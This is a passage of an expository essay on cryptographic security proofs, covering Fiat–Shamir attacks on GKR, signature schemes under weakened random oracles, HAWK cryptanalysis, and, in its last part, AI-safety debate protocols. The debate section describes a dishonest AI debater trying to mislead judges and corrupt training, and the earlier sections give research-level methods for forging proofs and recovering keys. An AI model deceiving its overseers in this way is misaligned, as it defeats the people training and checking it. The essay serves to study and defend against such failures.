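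With Fiat–Shamir, r is the hash of the circuit's digest, the claimed output and the commitment. The attacker therefore wants a circuit that calculates r and outputs r and r − 1. To calculate r, the circuit needs its own digest, but writing the digest into the circuit would change it. Khovratovich and colleagues therefore supplied the digest as the witness.

1. It treats the witness as a circuit digest.
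2. It computes the commitment to that witness.
3. It hashes the digest, the claimed output (0, 0) and the commitment to get a number γ.
4. It outputs γ and γ − 1.

The prover uses the circuit's own digest as the witness and claims that the output is (0, 0). The verifier hashes the same three things and gets r = γ, the point where the true and claimed lines agree. It therefore accepts the proof, even though the circuit's two outputs always differ by one and so no witness could make the claim true.

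The attack works with any hash function because the attacker only has to compute the function, and everyone who uses the system must be able to do that. It requires only that the proof system allow circuits deep enough to compute the hash and the commitment, plus a few extra layers.

### Who chooses the program

The attacker has to choose the program as well as the proof, and several cryptographers have doubted that the attack matters much in practice. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, expected no practical attacks to follow, because the result still applied only to highly contrived situations. Green, in *How to prove false statements?*, called the attack real but "wildly contrived". Eylon Yogev, who has worked on a repair, disagreed and told Quanta Magazine that someone could easily use the attack to steal money (*Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove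 Lies*, 2025).

The GKR attack is contrived in a different way from the 1998 signature schemes of Canetti and colleagues. Engineers could choose not to use those schemes. In the GKR attack, the proof system is standard and only the program is strange, which offers no protection if the attacker can submit the program.

A company that writes its own program and accepts proofs about no other is safe from the basic attack. But Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to corrupt a program without changing what it computes. Given any circuit and any false output y*, they add layers that compute γ and γ − 1, then return the true output if the two numbers differ by one and y* if they are equal. The numbers always differ by one, so the new circuit gives the same output as the old one on every input. The cheating prover pretends that both numbers were 0, which would make the output y*. The circuit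 has calculated γ to match a later challenge, where the pretended numbers and the real ones give the same value, so the verifier accepts. Since even testing every input would not reveal the change, the company would have to trust whoever wrote the program or inspect how it works.

An inspector could look for a copy of the hash function inside the circuit, but this would not always help. Some circuits run whatever code they receive as input, so an attacker could put the hash computation in the witness. Khovratovich and colleagues sketched such an attack with a variant of a quine, a program that outputs its own code. The attack needs a very deep circuit, which makes it less practical, though they found a less demanding version for some types of commitment. A circuit may also include the hash function for legitimate reasons. For example, a program that proves it has checked an earlier Fiat–Shamir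 proof must compute the hash to do so.

Older uses of Fiat–Shamir are less exposed. Fiat and Shamir originally aimed to turn identification schemes into signatures. Those schemes prove statements about particular problems in number theory, so a forger cannot submit a program. A forger cannot submit one to full domain hash either. Halevi thought the successful schemes might share some feature, and these examples suggest it may be that neither the designer nor the attacker can make the scheme compare its hash function with a second copy of itself. This is only a conjecture, and Khovratovich and colleagues warned that the lack of known attacks on other kinds of protocol does not mean that none exist.

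### What counts as a defect

A hash function's short description can itself count as a defect, because an attacker can use it and a random oracle has none. The forger in the 1998 scheme writes that description into a message. The claim that every attack exploits a defect is therefore still true, but only because every usable hash function has this one. An engineer who hears that a scheme is safe unless its hash function has a defect will naturally look for a function without defects, but under this definition no usable one exists.

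A further problem is that the GKR attack may not need even a short description. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, analysed a simple protocol with the same weakness. The prover commits to a witness, and the verifier accepts if the program gives the claimed output or if it outputs a zero followed by the random challenge. The second option is harmless as long as the challenge is chosen at random after the prover has fixed the program and the witness. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, an attacker can write a program that computes the challenge and outputs a zero followed by it. The attacker then claims that the output is all ones, and the verifier accepts even though the claim is false for every witness.

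Arnon and Yogev then kept the random oracle but let the program query it, as the prover and verifier can, and the attack still worked. The theorem that Fiat–Shamir is secure therefore does not relativise, meaning that it does not still hold when every party has access to the same black box. The usual proof fixes the protocol and the program before introducing the oracle, so the program cannot query it.

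In this example the ideal component fails along with the real one, so it makes little sense to blame the hash function. The attack is like a generic one, except that some of the queries come from inside the program. The original proof did not cover it because of an assumption about who could use the oracle. Someone who knew only that the scheme had a random oracle proof would never have found this assumption by searching SHA-256 for flaws.

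### Repairs and further attacks

Khovratovich and colleagues suggested limiting the circuits so that they cannot compute the hash function, either by restricting their depth or by making the function harder to compute. They did not know whether this would make the system secure. A reader commented under Schneier's post that Polyhedra, a blockchain infrastructure company, had applied mitigations. Arnon and Yogev thought that such limits were impractical in general. The verifier must also compute the hash, so if the hash were too hard for the program, the verifier would have to do more work than the program it was checking, although these systems are meant to let it do less.

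Their own repair, XFS, adds a puzzle that is slow to solve but quick for the verifier to check. The prover hashes the statement and its commitment to get the puzzle, solves it, and includes the solution in the hash that produces the challenge. The program cannot solve the puzzle because that takes more steps than the program has. The prover has enough time, but it cannot pass the solution to the program through the witness because it must commit to the witness before it learns the puzzle.

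Bitcoin's puzzles would not be safe here, because a program could guess a solution with a small but significant probability. Arnon and Yogev instead require the solver to build a large tree of hash values and reveal a random selection of its branches. An attacker who makes t₁ oracle queries before seeing the puzzle and t₂ afterwards succeeds with probability at most (t₁ + t₂ + 1)/2^λ, if t₂ is at most a quarter of an honest solver's work. λ is the number of branches revealed. With λ = 128 and 2^60 queries in total, this bound is about 2^-68.

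Arnon and Yogev proved XFS secure for suitable three-message protocols in a model where the program can query the oracle. This proof also has an ideal component, but it rules out a class of attacks that the older proof assumed could not happen. It does not cover GKR, which has many rounds and needs a short description of the circuit, including any hash function inside it. Arnon and Yogev argued that the known attack on GKR fails against XFS and that a new one would have to exploit GKR's structure in some other way. They also listed contrived protocols that XFS does not protect.

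*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, usually a set of equations that only a correct computation can satisfy. If the first challenge depends on the program rather than on the equations, and the programming language is expressive enough, an attacker who writes the program can get a false proof accepted. Variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. Fenzi's repair keeps the same hash function but computes the first challenge from the generated equations. Fenzi proved that the repaired system is as sound as the underlying protocol is for equations that no program generated.

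Other researchers have tried to do without the random oracle, as Canetti recommended in 1998. *Fiat-Shamir for Bounded-Depth Adversaries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. The approach has worked well for proofs, which are protocols that are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. For these, a hash family is safe if it is correlation intractable for one relation, the one between commitments and the challenges that would let a prover cheat. The 1998 impossibility result does not exclude this, because it concerns families that must handle every evasive relation at once. Researchers have built suitable families for several protocols, including the original form of GKR. In one well-known construction, the seed's length depends on how hard it is to compute the challenges that allow cheating.

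The version of GKR that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked is an argument, so it is sound only against provers with limited computing power, because a prover with unlimited power could find two witnesses that fit the same commitment. Chen and colleagues found that if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, no single hash family makes the transform safe for every argument, even when the attacker can use only circuits of a small, fixed depth. An engineer who wants a guarantee without a random oracle therefore has to choose a hash family that suits the protocol, and nobody yet knows how to do this for most arguments.

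## The view that defects must be matched to the schemes they break

In *How Risky is the Random-Oracle Model?* (2009), Leurent and Nguyen imagine an engineer who implements a scheme with a random oracle proof. Years later, the hard problem behind the proof is still hard, but the engineer learns that the hash function is less perfect than it seemed. The proof can't settle whether the engineer should worry. It suggests that an attack would have to exploit some property of the hash function, but it doesn't show whether the newly discovered property would be enough, or whether an attacker could steal the secret key or only obtain a signature on gibberish.

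The consequences of a defect vary widely between schemes. By 2009, computing an MD5 collision took a few seconds, and researchers had used such collisions to create a certificate for a rogue authority, which could then have vouched for fake websites. Yet nobody had a practical attack on HMAC-MD5, a common way of authenticating messages with MD5 and a secret key.

On this view, blaming the component helps only once we know which defect breaks which scheme and how much effort the attack takes. Cryptographers have tried to work this out by deliberately weakening the random oracle, searching protocols automatically, and giving the attacker stored information about the function.

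### Random oracles with one weakness

*Security of Digital Signature Schemes in Weakened Random Oracle Models* (Numayama, Isshiki and Tanaka, 2008) keeps the random oracle but gives the attacker a tool that defeats one of the oracle's properties. A collision finder returns a random pair of inputs that share an output. A second-preimage finder takes an input and returns another input with the same output. A preimage finder takes an output and returns an input that produces it.

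Full domain hash fails if the attacker has the collision finder. The attacker gets two messages with the same hash, asks the owner to sign one, and presents the signature with the other. The signature is valid for both because the owner signs only the hash.

Adding a random salt prevents this. In a variant called PFDH, the owner picks a fresh random string r for each signature, signs H(M‖r), and publishes r as part of the signature. The collision finder returns two messages with salts already attached, so the collision is useless unless the owner happens to pick the right salt. Suppose a forger obtains 2^30 signatures, 2^30 collisions and 2^60 hash values, and the salt has 128 bits. The forger's chance of success then exceeds the chance of inverting RSA by at most about 2^-38, by a bound that Numayama and colleagues proved.

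The second-preimage finder defeats PFDH because the attacker can use it after the owner has chosen the salt. The attacker gets a signature on M with salt r, then uses the finder to get another input with the same hash as M‖r. The attacker splits this input into a new message M′ and a new salt r′. The old signature, with r′ in place of r, is valid for M′.

Numayama and colleagues designed two further variants to resist the stronger tools.

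| Scheme | Value the owner signs | With a collision finder | With a second-preimage finder | With a preimage finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full domain hash | H(M) | insecure | insecure | insecure |
| PFDH | H(M‖r) | secure | insecure | insecure |
| PFDH+ | H(M‖G(r)) | secure | secure | insecure |
| PFDH⊕ | H(M‖r) ⊕ r | secure | secure | secure |

PFDH+ hashes the salt with another function, G, before attaching it. The second-preimage finder now gives the attacker a new message and a new value of G(r), but the signature must contain r itself, and recovering r from G(r) requires a preimage finder. PFDH⊕ also combines the salt bit by bit with the hash. If the attacker finds another input with the same hash, that input comes with a different salt, so the combined value changes and the old signature is not valid for it.

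All four schemes are secure with an ordinary random oracle if RSA is hard to invert, so this result does not help an engineer choose between them. An engineer who expects the hash function to weaken could use the table instead.

The table can mislead, however, because a real defect may give the attacker more than the corresponding tool does. Leurent and Nguyen point out that PFDH is vulnerable to collisions in practice if H follows the Merkle–Damgård design. If two messages with the same number of blocks collide, the function is in the same internal state after processing either one, so they still collide after the owner appends a salt. A signature on one is then valid for the other, whatever the salt. PSS, which Bellare and Rogaway designed to have a tighter proof, has the same problem.

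Hashing the salt first, as H(r‖M), stops this attack, since the attacker would have to find a collision before knowing how the input begins. The random oracle proof is valid for both orders, so a designer who looked only at the proof would have had no reason to prefer either.

### When a collision reveals the secret key

Leurent and Nguyen found published schemes in which a collision reveals the secret key. Cryptographers had often assumed that a collision could at worst produce one forged signature.

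Their main example is a relative of Rabin signatures, which replace the RSA function with squaring modulo N, the product of two secret primes. A number that has a square root modulo N normally has four, and the signer returns one of them as the signature. Anyone who learns two different roots of the same number can factor N, unless the two add up to N. For example, the square roots of 4 modulo 77 are 2, 9, 68 and 75. An attacker who learns 2 and 9 can subtract 2 from 9 to get 7, a factor of 77.

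The owner must therefore never reveal two such roots. In 2008, Daniel Bernstein published a tight security proof for a version of the related Rabin–Williams scheme in which the owner picks a root at random but returns the same root whenever asked to sign the same message again. This precaution fails if the attacker has a collision, meaning two different messages with the same hash. The owner picks a root for each message independently, but because the hashes match, both signatures are roots of the same number. Half the time, the attacker can use them to factor N. A collision also exposes the master key of an identity-based encryption system that Boneh, Gentry and Hamburg published in 2007.

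The owner can repair the scheme with a small change, deriving the choice of root from a secret key and the hash of the message instead of the message itself. Colliding messages then get the same root, so a collision gives the attacker a forgery but not the key. The random oracle proof covers this version too.

This could have affected a real standard, IEEE P1363, which included a Rabin–Williams signature without a tight proof. A committee that valued tight proofs might have replaced it with Bernstein's version. The standard's hashing method turned any SHA-1 collision into a collision of the full-length hash, and the best estimate at the time was that finding a SHA-1 collision would take 2^61 operations. Bernstein's version, despite its better proof, would have let anyone who could do that much computation steal keys.

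Collision resistance alone would not make these schemes safe. Suppose an attacker finds two messages where the first hash is four times the second modulo N. Doubling any root of the second hash gives a root of the first, so signatures on the two messages again reveal two roots of one number. VSH, a hash function with a proof of collision resistance, makes such pairs easy to find if it uses the same N as the signature scheme. Nobody had proposed combining them, but the example shows that a list of standard hash properties may omit the one a particular scheme needs.

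Leurent and Nguyen also examined the function that Bellare and Rogaway suggested in 1993 to replace a random oracle with long outputs. It splits the input into blocks, expands each block into a long string with part of MD5, and combines the strings bit by bit. An attacker can vary each block separately and search for strings that combine to the desired output. For 1024-bit outputs, Leurent and Nguyen could find a preimage in about 2^67 operations, against roughly 2^1024 for a random oracle. In another version of the paper, they reduced the figure to a practical 2^30. Replacing MD5 with a stronger function would not have helped, because the weakness lies in how the construction combines the blocks.

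The damage from this defect again depends on the scheme. With RSA full domain hash, the attacker can forge a signature on any message. The attacker multiplies the message's hash by r^e for a random r, finds a second message that hashes to the result, has the owner sign it, and divides that signature by r. With Rabin signatures, the attacker squares a number, finds a message that hashes to the square, and has the owner sign it. Half the time, the attacker can then compute the key from the signature and the original number.

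### Searching protocols automatically

Working out such attacks by hand is slow, especially for protocols in which two parties exchange several messages. In *Hash Gone Bad*, Cheval, Cremers and colleagues automated the search. They classified realistic weaknesses by which collisions the attacker can find, how it can extend hashed inputs, whether it can control outputs, and whether outputs leak their inputs. These combine into 264 attackers, from one who faces a random oracle to one who can do nearly anything. Their software looks for the weakest attackers that break a protocol and the strongest that the protocol withstands.

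Cheval and colleagues analysed 20 protocols, 15 using existing computer models and 5 using new ones. A first pass, which assumed only that collisions or preimages exist and gave the attacker no control over them, found one potential attack among the 20 when outputs did not leak their inputs. The full search on the 5 new models found more. Of the ten attacks the researchers considered most meaningful, five were new, one was a variant of a known attack, and four had already been found by hand. None was a completely new break serious enough to require a warning to the protocol's maintainers. Cheval and colleagues suspected this was because earlier researchers had studied several of the same protocols.

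The clearest match between defect and protocol concerns Sigma′, a simplified relative of the protocols that secure web and remote connections. Each party signs a hash of the messages it has seen, to prove that both saw the same conversation. An attacker between them can change the messages if the two altered conversations have the same hash. This requires a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts with two different texts and finds endings that make their hashes equal. The hashes must also stay equal when the same text is added to both, as the Merkle–Damgård design allows. Finding the collision takes about 2^39 operations for MD5 and 2^63.4 for SHA-1. Without chosen-prefix collisions, the software could prove authentication and secrecy, even against an attacker who can find preimages, extend hashes and choose outputs.

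Telegram's key exchange still used SHA-1, for which collision attacks exist. The search found no attack on the key exchange, even with chosen-prefix collisions, preimages, extensions and leaked inputs. It found one only when the attacker could influence the hash outputs, some of which serve as secrets. Cheval and colleagues still recommended that Telegram upgrade its hash functions, but the weak hash is a much less urgent problem than a stolen key.

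Two of the ten attacks needed no weakness in the hash. In the model of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, each side sends a list of the algorithms it supports, and both sides hash the lists joined end to end. An attacker can add text to the end of one list and the same text to the start of the other. The two sides then read different lists but hash the same string, so even a random oracle would return the same value. Real SSH prevents this by including length fields. An early version of the European Union's system for linking Covid-19 contact-tracing apps had this flaw, which its developers fixed before deployment.

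This kind of search covers only the weaknesses that somebody has written down. The 2025 attack on GKR works with every hash function, so the search would not have found it with any of the 264 attackers. But an engineer can use the search to check whether a newly reported collision attack matters for a protocol already in use, which cannot be learned from an ordinary random oracle proof.

### Attackers with stored advice

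A hash function stays the same for years, so an attacker can study it in advance and store the results. The usual random oracle proof doesn't cover this, because in it the function is picked only when the attack begins. In 2007, Dominique Unruh proposed a model in which the attacker first receives a limited amount of advice about the whole oracle, and proved that the RSA-OAEP encryption scheme remains secure in that model.

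Advice can include a long list of collisions, so, as Numayama and colleagues note, a scheme that is secure with advice is also secure with their collision finder. The same reasoning doesn't extend to the preimage finders, because the attacker chooses its queries to them only during the attack.

Coretti, Dodis and Guo (2018), in *Non-Uniform Bounds in the Random-Permutation, Ideal-Cipher, and Generic-Group Models*, calculated how much S bits of advice help an attacker who then makes T queries. They studied several ideal components, including a random permutation of N values. Without advice, an attacker who is given a random output finds its input with probability about T/N. Advice raises this probability to about ST/N.

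Coretti and colleagues showed that S bits of advice, which could be any summary of the permutation, help an attacker about as much as knowing the permutation at some P points while the rest remains random. The proof replaces the advice with these known points. For tasks such as finding an input, P can be about ST, and the replacement changes the attacker's chance of success by at most a factor of about two.

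Without advice, an attacker who makes T = 2^60 queries to a permutation of 128-bit strings (N = 2^128) succeeds with probability about 2^-68. If the attacker can also store S = 2^50 bits of advice, or about 140 terabytes, this is roughly as good as knowing the permutation at ST = 2^110 points. The target is one of these points with probability 2^-18, and the queries at other points add only 2^-68. Allowing for the factor of two, the attacker's chance of success is at most about 2^-17, or one in 131,000. Nobody can improve this bound by much, because Martin Hellman described an attack in 1980 that achieves roughly ST/N.

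The same correction applies to generic groups, where the chance of finding a discrete logarithm rises from about T²/N to about ST²/N. On a 256-bit elliptic curve, a generic attacker with 2^85 bits of advice would have a good chance of success after 2^85 operations, compared with 2^128 without advice. Nobody could store that much advice, but the gap is too large to ignore when choosing key sizes.

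Coretti and colleagues call the usual rule, that a natural scheme is as secure with a good real component as with the ideal one, "blatantly false" when an attacker can prepare in advance. Their model gives the attacker unlimited time to prepare, which overstates the danger. But the attacks need only a component that is fixed and public beforehand, as nearly every real one is, and they work even if the hash function or group has no flaw. The standard remedy is to add a random salt to each use, since the attacker can't prepare for every salt. The bounds don't cover structural defects such as the extension property of Merkle–Damgård functions, because the component in the model is still random apart from what the attacker has stored.

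### An altered ECDSA signature

Matching defects to schemes can also help with proofs that use an ideal group. ECDSA is a widely used signature scheme on elliptic curves. Daniel Brown proved in the generic group model that nobody who sees an ECDSA signature can turn it into a different valid signature. In 2002, Jacques Stern, David Pointcheval, John Malone-Lee and Nigel Smart pointed out that anyone can do this on real curves.

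An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The verifier uses s, the message's hash and the public key to calculate a point on the curve, and accepts if the point's x-coordinate matches r. Replacing s with −s turns the point into its mirror image, which has the same x-coordinate. On the curve y² = x³ + 7 modulo 11, for example, (2, 2) and (2, 9) are mirror images. So if (r, s) is a valid signature on a message, so is (r, −s).

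Replacing s in a signature with its negative, which takes one subtraction, produces a second valid signature on a message that the owner has already signed, but no signature on a new message. This defect cannot occur in the generic group model, because there a point and its mirror image have unrelated random labels. It is a problem for a payment system that identifies transactions by hashing them together with their signatures, but not for a website that only checks who signed a document. A system that needs unique signatures can accept only those that use the smaller of s and its negative.

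### A hash that left out two values

Programmers can also depart from the design that the proof covers. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov, 2026) describes a flaw that auditors found in September 2023 in code for checking proofs on Linea, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Linea had not yet released the code.

To save work, the verifier combined several checks into one. Suppose an honest proof makes two quantities, a and b, zero. The verifier can pick a random number u and test whether a + ub is zero. If a or b is not zero, at most one value of u will hide the error. But a cheating prover who knows in advance that u will be 3 can choose b = 1 and a = −3, and pass.

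With the Fiat–Shamir transform, u should be a hash of everything the prover has sent. The flawed code left the last two values of the proof out of the hash. A cheating prover could therefore calculate u first, then solve two linear equations to find values that made the combined check succeed. The verifier would always accept the resulting proof of a false statement. On a network like Linea, this could let the prover claim other people's assets.

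Replacing the hash function with a random oracle would not have prevented the attack, because the prover could have queried the oracle just as early. The design was not at fault either, since Ciobotaru and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions about the underlying groups, that the combined check is sound if the verifier chooses u after receiving the last two values. The maintainers of gnark, the software library that contained the flaw, fixed it in October 2023 by adding those two values to the hash. To find such a mistake, an auditor has to compare the code with the specification; studying the hash function would not help.

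Mistakes in how a scheme uses its components seem to be common. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, August 2026) reports failures in eight published constructions examined with AI agents. One was a commitment, a digital version of a sealed envelope, that its sender could open to reveal any message. Every failure was in the construction built on the underlying assumption, not in the assumption itself. The paper reports these eight cases and three others that did not fail, so its results do not show how often published schemes fail. They do suggest that a cryptanalyst should check how a scheme uses its hard problem before trying to solve that problem.

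### The assumption behind HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The attack targets the hard mathematical problem that HAWK's security relies on, not its hash function.

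A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. In HAWK, the secret key is a set of short vectors that generates a simple lattice, and the public key records their lengths and the angles between them. Recovering the key means finding a hidden transformation between two lattices that are really the same, which cryptographers call the lattice isomorphism problem. HAWK uses a version with more algebraic structure, the module lattice isomorphism problem, and its designers chose key sizes assuming that this structure gives an attacker no large advantage.

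Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved in *HAWK* (2025) that an attacker who knew a nontrivial symmetry of the lattice could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size, which would undermine the assumption. They left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) showed that the algebraic structure provides one, and that an attacker can recover it by finding a shortest vector in a lattice computed from the public key.

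For HAWK-256, a small version the designers published as a challenge, this leads to shortest-vector problems in dimension 129. Straznickas and Weis report that the best earlier attack worked on blocks of dimension 211. The expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The attack still takes exponential time, so it remains impractical against larger keys, and doubling the key size would restore the intended security. But *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, which larger keys would reduce, and that the scheme is now very unlikely to become a standard.

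Two other results on HAWK show why it matters to say exactly which assumption has failed. *Cryptanalysis of Rank-2 Module-LIP with Symplectic Automorphisms* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found a different symmetry that invalidated an assumption in HAWK's analysis of forgery, but gave no attack on HAWK itself. The designers changed the assumption to exclude that symmetry and kept the scheme. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) showed that HAWK lacked some claimed protections against people who register malicious public keys, because its verifier hardly checked whether a key was valid. Dao did not attack the lattice problem or the hash.

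HAWK's defect was where people had been looking. Two months before the attack, NIST, the US standards agency, had named HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" as a primary challenge, in a statement discussed in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (Mattsson and Apon, 2026). The warning was useful because the doubtful assumption was a precise mathematical problem, and van Gent and Pulles had identified a specific kind of symmetry to look for. The AI model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find one.

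A panel of cryptographers made a similar assessment in November 2026, after Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for some problems on structured lattices. According to the panel's statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm needs far more computation to attack the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. Anthropic had found no improved attack on unstructured lattices. The panel expected the algorithm to improve, so it advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards but to choose the highest security level that each application can support.

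## The view that a debate proof confines failures to the judge

The panel that assessed the new lattice algorithm could give organisations specific advice because cryptographers had already written down what each scheme assumes. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving compare debate with cryptographic protocols and ask for proofs about AI training that rest on equally explicit assumptions about computation and also match how trained systems behave in practice. They accept that such a proof would not guarantee that an AI behaves exactly as intended, but they think it would be rigorous evidence for choosing one training set-up over another. UK AISI, where Irving now works, argues in *Computational Complexity Theory* that high-assurance alignment will require formal guarantees as well as observation.

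The strongest version of this view is that once a debate protocol has a proof, a lying debater cannot corrupt training by skill alone, so any failure must be in the judge. The theorem that comes closest to supporting this dates from 2023.

### A program that consults people

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) had in mind tasks such as drafting a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and an expert would have to read the whole document to grade a single training example. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State and gained enormous power from a few phrases whose effect the legislators did not notice. To catch these phrases, the legislators would have needed an equally skilled opponent of Moses to read the drafts.

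The model has four parts.

- The human oracle, H, answers yes-or-no questions. Besides human judgement, it can represent other sources that a program can only query, such as a search engine or a camera.
- The program, M, is a list of instructions in ordinary language. It takes T steps, and any step may put a question to H. The correct answer is defined as whatever M would output if H answered every question.
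- Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue for opposite outputs. They can also query H, which in practice means that they predict what a person would say.
- The verifier decides who wins. Only the verifier's queries to H take up human time.

The main example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher plans to search the literature, discard any study with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. The researcher will then combine the results statistically and look for reasons why the studies differ. This plan is M, and the existing literature is its input. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes judgement, so that step requires a query to H for every study.

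If the search finds 400 studies, an expert who supervised the review directly might have to answer 400 questions to grade one attempt. Brown-Cohen and Irving want to give the AI the same incentives as if the expert had answered them all, while asking the expert hardly any.

### One disputed step

In the basic protocol, H has one fixed answer to each question. Alice claims that M outputs yes, and Bob claims that it outputs no.

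1. Alice writes out all T steps of running M, with a predicted answer for each question to H.
2. Bob names one step as wrong.
3. The verifier reads that step and the earlier results it depends on, and checks it, asking H at most one question. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

If M outputs yes, Alice can write the true transcript, and any step that Bob names will pass. If M outputs no, Alice's transcript must end in the wrong answer, so it must differ from the true one somewhere. Bob runs M, compares the two transcripts, and names the first step where they differ. All the earlier steps are correct, so the named step does not follow from them, and the verifier rejects it.

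Suppose a faithful review would conclude that caffeine does not help, but Alice wants the review to conclude that it does. Alice might exclude an unfavourable trial by predicting that experts would call it clearly flawed, or might slip a mistake into the statistics. If Bob points to the excluded trial, the verifier asks an expert about that trial and none of the other 399 studies. If Bob points to the statistics, the verifier redoes one step of the calculation without asking anyone.

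Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for a program of T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T operations to win, however long the dishonest debater computes. The log T factor comes from keeping track of positions in the transcript. For a program of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does 20 million operations, up to a constant factor. The verifier asks a person at most one question instead of up to a million.

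In another version, Alice, rather than the researcher, proposes the plan and gives a step-by-step argument that it is sound. M then consists of checking that argument and carrying out the plan, and the debate proceeds as before. This version covers any problem for which people could, given enough time, check a proposed solution by working through a written argument of manageable length.

In the 2023 model, lying is provably harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues had left this claim to experiments. Their 2018 theory could not establish it for realistic debaters because it gave both sides unlimited computing power. One of their examples is counting the primes up to a given number. There are 25 primes up to 100. If Alice says 26, she must also say how many fall in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers must be wrong, and Bob identifies it. They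 keep halving the range, and after about seven rounds a single number is left. It might be 91, which Alice has counted as prime and the judge finds to be 7 × 13.

This is easy for the judge, but the debaters have to know the true counts. For numbers 200 binary digits long, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^100 operations. If honest debaters needed that much computation, a real AI system might be able to use little computation to tell a lie that no other system had enough computation to refute. The 2023 protocol avoids this problem whenever T is small enough to be practical.

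During training, two models play this game against each other, and human raters answer only the verifier's questions. The side with the correct answer always has a winning strategy and enough compute to carry it out, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that self-play rewards honesty. Once the system is in use, the models still debate, but no human takes part. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. The human oracle therefore affects the debate in deployment only through what the models have learned about it.

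### Judges who answer with probabilities

Experts often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to an H that answers yes to each question with some fixed probability, independently each time it is asked.

Alice goes through the program step by step. At each question, she states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 0.75 for the claim that a certain trial is flawed. The debate then needs a yes or a no to continue, and neither debater may choose it. Each debater instead supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. This is below 0.75, so the answer is yes and the debate continues as if the trial is flawed. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is truly random.

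Bob can stop the debate at any step where Alice's probability looks wrong. The verifier then puts that question to many raters. If the share who call the trial flawed is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins.

Alice could still cheat by a tiny amount at every step. Suppose a program asks 1,000 questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. If each answer is yes with probability 0.999, the program outputs yes only 37% of the time. If Alice claims that each probability is 1, the program always outputs yes, although each claim is off by only a tenth of a percentage point.

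The theorem therefore requires the program to be stable. If H's probabilities change by at most δ, the probability that the program outputs yes can change by at most Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human answers the verifier needs grows with K² but not with T. In the example with 1,000 questions, K is over 600, so K² is far more than 1,000 and debate saves no human answers. If the program instead took a majority vote of 1,000 answers, each yes with probability 0.9, K would be below 3.

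With a stable program, the correct side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result can bring this as close to 100% as desired. But the constants in the published protocol are very large. Even when K is 1, the verifier collects about 20 million answers to measure the raters' share, and accepts Alice's estimate only if it is within about 0.2 percentage points of that share. The number of answers does not grow with T, but it can still be too large to collect in practice. The team also checked a version of the proof by computer, with different constants, and a tighter analysis would probably reduce the number. With only 100 raters, though, the measured share would differ from a true share of 75% by more than four percentage points about a third of the time.

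### Why the proof needs two debaters

Complexity theorists already knew how a weak verifier could check a powerful computer's work without a second debater. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted prover can convince an efficient verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

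Shamir's proof rewrites logic as algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1−x)(1−y). The verifier can also evaluate these expressions at other numbers. At x = 5 and y = 7, for example, "x and y" equals 35. That value has no logical meaning, but checking claims at a random number lets the verifier catch most false ones, as in the GKR protocol.

People cannot take part in such a check. An expert can say whether a study is flawed, but cannot answer that question about a study whose description has a 5 where a 0 or 1 should be. Some polynomial agrees with H on every actual question, but computing its value at even one other point could require first asking H every possible question.

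Irving's team at UK AISI therefore holds that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it stays true whatever black box the parties share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem becomes false for some black boxes, and it is false even when the black box is a random oracle.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain why no single-prover proof can relativise for all computations. Suppose a program asks H a million questions and outputs yes only if every answer is yes. A lone prover claims that they all are, but one is no. A verifier who checks 1,000 answers at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the no. An honest second debater would point it out, so the verifier would have to check only that answer.

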